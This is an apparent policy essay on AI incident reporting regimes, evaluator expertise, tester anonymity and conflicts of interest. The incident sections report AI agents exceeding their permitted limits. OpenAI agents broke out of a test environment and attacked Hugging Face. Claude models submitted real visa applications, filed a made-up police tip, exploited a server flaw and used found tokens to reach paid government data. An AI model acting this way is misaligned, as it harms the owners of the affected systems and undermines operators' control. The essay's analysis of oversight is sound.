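The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's behaviour and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

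This is much closer to raw data than any test information the American states require. Samwald and colleagues explain that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time anyone notices the harm. The Code therefore requires companies to set up record-keeping in advance. The same reasoning applies to an odd test result, which may look important only months later.

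California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours.

Reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials did not consider this reportable under the state's law, SB 53. The law covers a developer's loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company will rarely do. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

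OpenAI notified the European authorities. However, GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident, so the AI Office would largely depend on the company's account of why its agents attacked.

### The visa applications and the false police tip

The federal demand for incident reports followed a smaller set of events at Anthropic. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites without permission. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

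In one test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Aydogan reports that the model sent one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

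Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the model's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was probably inventing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the crime centre.

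Other cases were closer to hacking. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code, and used the flaw to run commands and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to reach data that the government charged for.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The government agreed about what had happened but described it more harshly. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that refers to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". If developers were required to report only the incidents they considered serious,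 they might not have reported any of these.

### "Not optional", with no penalty named

That statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force said that every AI company must notify the parties affected by an incident and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation, not an option. It also expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". RMF24, a Polish broadcaster, reported that Clayton had demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic, including towards the public.

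The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, and press accounts mention no statute behind it like the one Biden relied on in 2023. A company that ignored the force might still face an investigation under an existing law. The Justice Department has since created its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. But the threat is vague, and a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether silence would break any law.

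The demand also covers only incidents. Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model gives novices a great deal of help with a dangerous pathogen, but the model never leaves the test environment. The October statement would not require the company to tell anyone, because there was no breach and no injured party. BIS's lapsed rule would have required it to report that result.

### What counts as an incident

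A few days later the force put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer describes their central term, the "super intelligence control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

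Under that definition, the visa applications probably qualify and a jailbreak doesn't, because in a jailbreak a person is directing the model. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Developers can share both control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

This brings incident reports closer to reports of anomalous test results. If a model tries and fails to leave its test environment, a developer might omit that anomaly from a summary of average scores, but under the guidance it could be a near miss worth sharing. The agencies also advise companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and reconstruct what the agents did. A regulator would need these records to check a disputed test, but a company can decline to keep them.

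Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against the company that wrote it, since a good report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. To ease this worry, the European Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects companies less than the safe harbours Kolt and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in a report.

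The US administration seems to be moving towards incentives as well. At the task force's 12 November meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also discussed relief from legal liability, but accounts differ on who would receive it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described the relief as meant for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks.

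CNA's account of the official statement fits Geller's version better, because it refers to banks, energy suppliers and other critical services coming forward without fear of legal consequences. If Geller's version is right, the relief would help victims of an AI attack report it but do little for a developer whose model was responsible.

### When the clock starts

The Philadelphia police complained about a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. The model submitted it on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The company notified the department in early October.

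Even if the European or Californian rules had covered the tip, their deadlines would have started only on 28 September, so a shorter deadline would have saved a few days at most. Shortening the other 72 days would take a rule requiring companies to monitor what their models do during tests, or at least to review the logs within a fixed time. The European Code partly does this by telling companies to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and social media, but a tip that the police had filtered out as spam would not have appeared in any of them.

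A deadline would have mattered more in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from the government agency Services Australia and three other systems. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government in mid-September. That was at least two weeks later, so a five-day limit like Europe's would have required OpenAI to report sooner. An urgent review recommended that Australia consider compulsory notification within set times. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November but has not yet made notification compulsory.

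## What should a report say about the testers' expertise?

California's law lets a developer summarise its tests for biological risks without saying whether any of the testers knew any biology. Testers without that knowledge can fail to recognise a dangerous answer. For example, if a model describes a method for growing a pathogen, someone with no laboratory training may not be able to tell whether it would work.

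The Future of Life Institute told BIS in 2024 that tests run mostly by non-experts could create "a false sense of security". Leading nuclear, chemical and biological specialists might find a model's most dangerous abilities, it said, but people less familiar with those fields, or with how the risks show up in AI systems, might miss them.

The testers' expertise matters most when they report finding no dangerous answers. An official can check an amateur's report of a dangerous answer by asking a specialist to read that answer, but can only check a report of none by having a specialist read everything the model produced or by running the test again.

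### Six facts about each tester

The institute wanted BIS to receive an anonymised profile of each evaluator, containing at least:

- Field of expertise. This suggests whether the person could recognise a dangerous answer, provided the field is narrow enough. "Biology" covers both virologists and ornithologists.
- Years of experience in that field. Someone who has spent ten years in a laboratory is more likely to know which steps usually fail, and so which of a model's tips would really help.
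- Previous experience of red-teaming AI systems. If practised testers can't get past a model's refusals, the refusals are probably fairly strong. If newcomers can't, an official learns much less.
- Professional certifications. These are most useful in cybersecurity, which has established exams. A certificate in AI red-teaming would mean less, because the field has no settled best practices to examine people on.
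- Type of employer, such as a security consultancy, a non-profit or an AI company. This hints at what the person may know that isn't public.
- Any affiliation or relationship that could look like a conflict of interest, which is a separate matter from competence.

A tester's employer can matter a good deal for weapons testing. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) noted in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that some CBRN tests need classified or highly specialised knowledge, and that developers may have to find it in government agencies or pay more for it. If nobody on a team has worked for such an agency, the team probably couldn't test for dangers that only classified knowledge would reveal.

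None of the six fields records what each person did in the test. Without that, an official can easily misread the rest of the profile.

### Three jobs called "evaluator"

A red-team exercise needs someone to draw out the model's abilities and someone to judge what it produces. An uplift study also has participants, whose performance the researchers measure. People use the word "evaluator" for all three roles. In one example, the Future of Life Institute imagines 100 biologists probing a model for help with weapons and calls them "evaluator-experts", which leaves unclear whether they are testing the model or are participants in an uplift study.

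The person drawing out the model's abilities mainly needs to be good with AI models. That includes knowing how to get past refusals, which tools to connect, and whether a poor answer means the model can't do the task or the request was badly worded. Some knowledge of the subject also helps, since a tester who doesn't understand an answer won't know what to ask next.

Participants should resemble the people the study is about. A developer that wants to know whether its model helps novices should recruit novices, so reporting that none of them had studied biology is evidence of a sound design. Virologists might do so well without the model that it could add little to their scores, and the study would then miss a large benefit to novices.

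Graders need to know more than the participants do. A novice's plan for producing a toxin may look complete but lack an essential step, or look wrong but work, and only a specialist is likely to notice. If a program does the grading, whoever wrote its marking guide needs that expertise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore asks separately for the qualifications of the marking guide's authors, the graders and the human comparison group.

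A report that pools the experience of participants and graders can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. Suppose a study has 36 participants with no experience of biology and four graders with 30 years each. The average across all 40 people is three years, which overstates the participants' experience and greatly understates the graders'.

The same problem affects red-team results. Suppose three companies each test a different model with 200 requests for help with biological weapons (the figures are invented). Each company's graders mark four answers as dangerous. Each company had set five as the threshold for concern, so all three report "no concern".

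The teams, however, differ in how many of the dangerous answers within a model's reach they can draw out, and in how many of those they recognise. Dividing the four marked answers by both shares gives a rough estimate of how many dangerous answers a fully skilled team would have found:

| Team | Share drawn out | Share recognised | Estimated dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists who grade their own results | 100% | 10% | 40 |
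| Biologists who have never tested an AI model | 10% | 90% | 44 |
| Security specialists, with biologists as graders | 100% | 90% | 4 |

On this estimate, two of the models would give about ten times as many dangerous answers as the third, though all three reports reach the same conclusion. An official would never know the true percentages, but could tell which reports to doubt from a profile that listed the security specialists and biologists by role. The profile would also show whether the weakness was in how the testers questioned the model or in how they graded its answers.

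### What published reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for describing the circumstances of a test, which a developer could add to its existing model report. The researchers drew the format's contents from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with specialists.

The format's questions about the evaluators cover their expertise and background. The expertise questions overlap with the Future of Life Institute's, but also cover whether the evaluators know the particular technology and whether anyone trained them for this test. The background questions cover their past evaluations, the groups whose perspectives they represent, and aggregated demographic information. Background matters more for some tests than for others. For example, a team from one country may miss insults that people elsewhere would recognise, but its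 nationality matters little when testing whether malicious software runs.

The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and February 2025, to see what developers and outside testers already disclose. They gave each report zero for leaving an item out, one for covering it minimally and two for covering it comprehensively. Twelve of the 20 gave some detail about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Seven specified the resources the evaluators had, such as time, computing power and access to the model. Three discussed how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but mostly for the people who provided a human comparison score rather than for the testers.

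The reports averaged 0.75 out of two for describing the evaluators and 1.25 for describing what they had tested. Outside testers were not reliably better than developers. METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI each had a report that scored zero for describing its evaluators. Practice also varied within companies. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores from 0.56 to 1.44 across all the items, which suggests that its teams did not use a common template.

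These scores use a crude three-point scale and measure what a report disclosed rather than the quality of the testing. The sample ends before the final version of the European Code, so newer reports may disclose more.

The ten specialists whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed offered some reasons for the gaps. People in the field mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. Report writers may lack time, or may believe that a good technical description is enough to show the evaluation's quality. Reputation may work well enough while a handful of well-known organisations do most of the outside testing, but it will help officials less if many new firms enter the market.

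Developers' policies can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one that commits the developer to testing by internal security teams, "supplemented by external experts". The policy doesn't specify what those experts must know, so the developer could comply by using experts in the wrong subject.

### Who counts as qualified in Europe

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, six of which were laws, bills or official guidance from particular jurisdictions. Of those six, only the EU's rules, which were still partly in draft at the time, called for reports to say who the evaluators were.

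The final Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. It gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
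- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The Code requires both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators to test the model. To count as "adequately qualified", the external evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and, if they need access to commercial secrets, have agreed to protect them. The Code doesn't define "significant", though its examples for evaluation teams give companies a rough guide.

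A company may do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. Roughly, this means the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenario and has no known feature that would make it more dangerous. Some reference models may never have been tested externally, because models that were on the market before the Code was published can qualify. But a company can't use this exception for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, and outside testing matters most for those models.

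The other case is where the company looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint any, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could matter because suitable people are scarce. According to Kennedy and colleagues, most of those who can do expert testing at scale work for the AI companies. A regulator that requires a very high level of expertise may therefore leave companies with few independent evaluators to choose from.

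In its Model Report, a company must justify its choice of external evaluators by these criteria, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to report the qualifications of its own team. The criteria also don't distinguish between people who draw out a model's abilities and people who grade the results. A company could therefore truthfully describe a team as well qualified even if all its biologists worked on prompting and none on grading.

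### What a CV can't show

Credentials are only a rough guide to how well someone will test an AI model. The contest that supplied the red team for the 2024 exercise in Virginia was open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. Their performance decided who could join the red team, which later found the 139 weaknesses.

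This is evidence that open competition can find capable testers, but not that they are better than credentialed ones, since no team of specialists attempted the same tasks. The contest also concerned everyday harms, such as film spoilers, that anyone can recognise. Few people can recognise a workable route to a nerve agent. For CBRN tests, a contest might be a good way to choose the people who draw out the model's abilities, but graders would still need training in the subject.

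A regulator could ask for evidence of the testers' performance as well as their credentials. For instance, before the real test, a developer could give its team a practice model with ten known weaknesses and report how many the team found. A team that found nine would deserve more trust than one that found two, regardless of their members' credentials.

Even excellent testers need time. Ten virologists who spend one four-hour afternoon with a model put in 40 hours between them, while two who work on it for 20 eight-hour days put in 320, even though the larger team's profile would look more impressive. The European Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and Ee and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before its release.

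Testers also need enough computing power and the right version of the model. Ee and colleagues note that companies often limit how many requests outside users can make, and could lift that limit for external red teams. If testers who only had the public version found nothing dangerous, that may mean that its refusals held up for a few weeks, not that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge. A paper by France's AI evaluation institute, summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, lists expertise alongside time, computing power and access as limited resources that evaluators have to manage.

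An official can't judge a clean result from the testers' expertise alone. If the report has room for only a few lines about the testers, their hours worked and level of access are probably more useful than their exact years of experience. Someone with eight years in virology is unlikely to miss much that a colleague with twelve would catch, but either could miss a great deal if they had only one afternoon to test the model.

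### When an anonymous profile identifies someone

The Future of Life Institute asked for anonymised profiles of testers but didn't explain why they should be anonymous. Anonymity would probably matter most if a report were leaked or published, because testers could then be harassed, or approached by people who want to know what they learned about weapons. Its main purpose can't be to protect testers from the developer, which usually knows who they are.

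Leaving out a name may not prevent this. Suppose that 2,000 people in a country work on a dangerous family of viruses. If one in ten has more than 20 years' experience, one in 20 of those has red-teamed an AI model, and one in ten of those works for a non-profit, the profile fits a single person:

2,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1

The figures are invented, and real characteristics overlap less neatly, but the effect is well known. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that postcode, gender and date of birth together are enough to single out about 87% of Americans.

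AI models have made it cheaper to identify someone from a description. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Li used a language model with web search to look for publications matching the projects the scientists described. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, the model linked six to specific publications, including some theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

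Wen and Li then extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with people who weren't scientists, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also built a set of artificial interviews based on real people so they could check every answer. After they masked names and similar details, at least one AI model could still identify the person in 85.3% of a sample. That figure overstates the general risk, because the sample contained only interviews that a model had identified correctly before the masking.

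An interview contains far more detail than a six-line profile, so these rates don't apply to evaluators. But a report to a regulator also names the developer, the model and roughly when the test took place. Someone trying to identify a tester could combine those facts with conference talks, acknowledgements in papers and online CVs. Li adds that the risk can grow as people publish more. A profile that is safe when a developer files it might identify the tester two years later if they mention the project in a paper.

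The simplest protection is to make the profile less precise. "More than ten years in virology" is usually enough for an official, and fits many more people than "23 years studying smallpox relatives". *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a similar approach for interviews, in which a language model identifies the details an analyst needs, generalises the rest, and looks for phrases someone could search for online. But naming only a broad field may hide a mismatch between the tester's expertise and the task, since a virologist who studies tomato plants may not be the right person to grade answers about smallpox.

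Another option is to describe the team as a whole, as Staufer and colleagues suggest for evaluators' backgrounds. A developer might report that four of its six graders had doctorates in microbiology and that all six had at least five years' laboratory experience. It should report each role separately to avoid the misleading average in the example of the 40 people. Grouping gives little protection to members of a very small team and none to someone working alone.

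Wen and Li also tried replacing identifying details with plausible false ones, which halved the AI models' average accuracy. A developer can't use that method in a report to a regulator, because the report would then contain false information.

The developer could instead give the full profiles to the regulator in confidence and publish only the grouped version. Officials would still get the detail they need, but its confidentiality would depend on the regulator's security. Under the European Code, external evaluators can send a description of their access and resources directly to the AI Office rather than through the developer, and they could send their qualifications the same way.

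None of these methods can guarantee anonymity for a lone specialist in a tiny field, and the developer should say so before the person agrees to take part. When Li told Anthropic about the identified scientists, the company replied that the scientists had consented to the release of their interviews and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li thought participants might reasonably have expected more. An evaluator who knows the risk in advance can ask for a vaguer profile, accept being identifiable, or turn the work down.

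## How should conflicts of interest be declared, and does declaring them help?

A skilled tester may still have a reason to find nothing wrong. AIS (2026), an association of information-systems researchers, defines a conflict of interest as a source of influence that competes with the aim of evaluating and reporting objectively. By that definition, a virologist who owns shares in the company whose model she tests has a conflict even if she reports every danger she finds. An official who has only her report can't tell whether it leaves any out.

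The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to know when an evaluator stood to gain from a developer's financial success or the model's release. It expected officials to examine such a test more closely, not to discard it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, similarly says that readers who know about a tie can decide whether they need further independent tests.

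Published reports rarely disclose how evaluators were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on nine items, and this item had the lowest average, 0.15 out of two.

### Seven ties

Employment is the most obvious conflict of interest. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, says that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves". An employee who finds a serious danger may delay a launch that colleagues have worked towards for a year. But that employee probably also knows the model better than any outsider, so regulators can't simply ignore internal tests.

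An evaluator who used to work for the developer may still own its shares. If they hold $500,000 worth and an alarming report would cut the share price by 10%, writing that report would cost them $50,000.

Fees create a conflict mainly through the hope of more work. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 for each assessment and the developer releases four models a year (the figures are invented). A harsh report lowers the chance of keeping the contract next year from 90% to 60%. The expected loss is larger than the fee for the report itself:

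(0.9 − 0.6) × 4 × $200,000 = $240,000

Doing other business with the same client adds to the pressure on an evaluator. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

An evaluator that refuses fees may still depend on the developer for access to its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess. The Future of Life Institute (2026) points to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR noted that it had limited access to information about the model. A developer that limits access can also refuse it next time, so an evaluator can see that a friendly report is safer even if the developer makes no threat.

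A developer with the right to approve publication can influence a report after testing ends. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms under which two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The paper also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. If a developer commissioned ten assessments and blocked the three worst, the seven published reports could all be accurate and still give the public too favourable a picture.

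Conflicts of interest that come from shared funders are harder to see. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that test AI or study how to test it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of them grew with money from the same circle of philanthropists, and that people move between these organisations, their funders and the AI companies. A donor with a stake in a developer might dislike a damaging report, while one who gives money because AI seems dangerous might prefer an alarming one. Agreement between two evaluators with the same main funder is also weaker evidence than agreement between two with separate funders.

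A tester with no current tie to the developer may still hope to work there later, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Few declarations would reveal that hope.

### What a useful declaration contains

A form that asks only "Do you have a conflict of interest?" leaves the person with the conflict to decide what counts. Questions about facts leave less room for judgement. For each tie, an official would need roughly the following:

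| Tie | What to declare |
|---|---|
| Employment | Jobs and consulting for the developer or its competitors in the past four years, with dates, and any work on the tested model |
| Equity | Shares and options in any AI developer, by value band, including those of close family |
| Fees and repeat work | The fee and who pays it; whether any of it depends on the findings; the developer's share of the evaluator's annual income; other contracts held or under discussion |
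| Access | What the evaluator asked for and what the developer refused; whether the developer can end access at will |
| Publication | Who can edit, delay or block the report; what they removed; any unpublished assessments for the same developer |
| Funders | Donors that supply a large share of income, and their known stakes in AI companies |
| Later jobs | Talks or offers during the test; a duty to report any job taken with the developer within a year |

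The four-year period comes from the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests in the 48 months before they submit a paper. Some of the entries describe an organisation and others a person. A complete declaration needs both kinds, because a tester may own shares even if the evaluating organisation has no financial conflicts.

Declarations also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues note that registered American audit firms must describe in writing all relationships that might reasonably bear on their independence, both before they accept a client and every year afterwards. The firms must also discuss the possible effects of these relationships and affirm that they are independent. A yearly update would suit AI testing because an evaluator may assess several models from the same developer within a year.

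### Drug trials and the limits of a form

Medicine has the longest record of comparing results by who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies found a benefit, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

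Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies may run trials mainly on products they have good reason to think will work. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. If there is bias, it probably enters through choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing the product with a weak rival treatment. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often. An official reading an AI developer's report therefore has reason to ask for the results as well as the conclusion, and to ask who chose the test.

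The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required declarations since the late 1990s, under Part 54 of its regulations. A company that applies to sell a drug must list the researchers who ran the relevant trials. For each one who isn't its employee, it must either certify that the person has no financial interest of the listed kinds or disclose the interest. The listed kinds are:

- pay that depends on the outcome of the trial;
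- a patent or other property right in the product;
- more than $50,000 of shares in a publicly traded sponsor, or any stake in a private one;
- other payments from the sponsor worth more than $25,000, apart from the cost of the trial.

The thresholds include the holdings of spouses and dependent children, and the limits on shares and payments continue to apply for a year after the trial. If an interest raises serious doubts about the data, the FDA can audit it, ask for further analysis, request another study, or refuse to rely on the trial.

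These powers make the rule more than paperwork only if officials use them. In 2009 the US health department's inspector general reported that 42% of the approved applications it examined lacked some of the required financial information. In 20% of the applications where researchers had disclosed an interest, neither the FDA nor the company took any action.

### Advice about a jar of coins

Disclosure can also make the person with the conflict behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and received written advice from another student who had examined it closely. The experimenters paid all the estimators and some of the advisers for accurate estimates. They paid the other advisers more when the estimator guessed too high, and told only some of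 those advisers' estimators about this conflict.

| Adviser's situation | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. The estimators discounted it more heavily, but not by enough, so their estimates still rose by $1.33. The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and some may have felt that a warning left them free to exaggerate.

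A regulator is in a somewhat different position from a student guessing at coins. It reads many reports, employs specialists, and can demand evidence or return to the same evaluator next year. The advisers in the experiment also had no reputation to protect. The experiment still suggests that officials who discount a result slightly after reading a declaration may not discount it enough.

In later experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Declarations may therefore help more if they are due before an evaluator accepts the work than if they come with the finished report, when it is too late to drop the contract or sell the shares.

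### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Everyone involved, including the regulator, knew about this conflict of interest.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the existing system. For the other group, they made four changes:

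- the researchers assigned each plant's auditor at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent engineers measured a random sample of plants again;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had reported at most about one violator in eight. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

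The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't cleanly separate their effects. The size of the effect may also be different for AI, because many of Gujarat's auditors were reporting false readings, while an AI evaluator is more likely to slant a judgement, for instance by calling a result "inconclusive". But the old system failed even though the conflict was public, and reports improved when someone else chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work. A declaration is probably most useful for deciding which tests to check again.

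An AI regulator could copy most of the arrangement. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each new model, and pay them from a fund to which all the developers contribute. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start it by convening the founding members and providing the initial money. An evaluator's fee would then no longer come from a single client. But if the developers also chose the evaluators through the industry body, firms known to be strict might still struggle to find work.

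Re-checking AI red-team results would be harder than re-checking in Gujarat, where an engineer could go back to the same chimney. A second red team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the original prompts, so the developer would have to keep all three.

Some protections don't require a new institution. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets out terms for assessing clinical AI products under which fees don't depend on favourable findings. Assessors fix the test scenarios and scoring criteria before they look at the system's answers, so an assessor who wants to please a client can't change the pass mark after seeing the score. The applicant may correct facts but doesn't control the ratings.

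### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, soon after several AI companies' leaders had endorsed giving outside evaluators employee-like access, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and several leaders of evaluation organisations, who have an interest of their own in more outside testing. It has five conditions:

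- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts.
- Companies should use several evaluators with different views and expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as security or privacy.
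- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue even when an evaluator reaches them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees.

These conditions go beyond disclosure. Secure funding makes evaluators less afraid of losing a client, and a right to publish stops a developer from suppressing a result. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator. However, the companies would still choose their evaluators, which the Gujarat researchers did not let the plants do.

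The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps. For example, its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the test, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer waiting.

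He gives examples from 2026. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He links to the disclosures in METR's report, so METR appears to have revealed the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. In another case, a former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the earlier job wasn't mentioned in the report's checklist.

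AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

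None of these examples shows that a tie changed a result, but an evaluator can evidently complete a checklist truthfully and still leave out the fact a reader most wants to know. Longer look-back periods and a question about job talks would fix much of that with little extra work.

European rules are still developing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what the Code of Practice's requirement for independent evaluators should mean in practice.

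### Conflicts inside government

Officials who receive or check the results can also have ties to AI developers. In 2026 the Trump administration removed the director of CAISI over his ties to Anthropic. His removal is not evidence that he favoured the company, but CAISI also tests models from Anthropic's competitors, and any competitor could have questioned a poor result while he was in charge.

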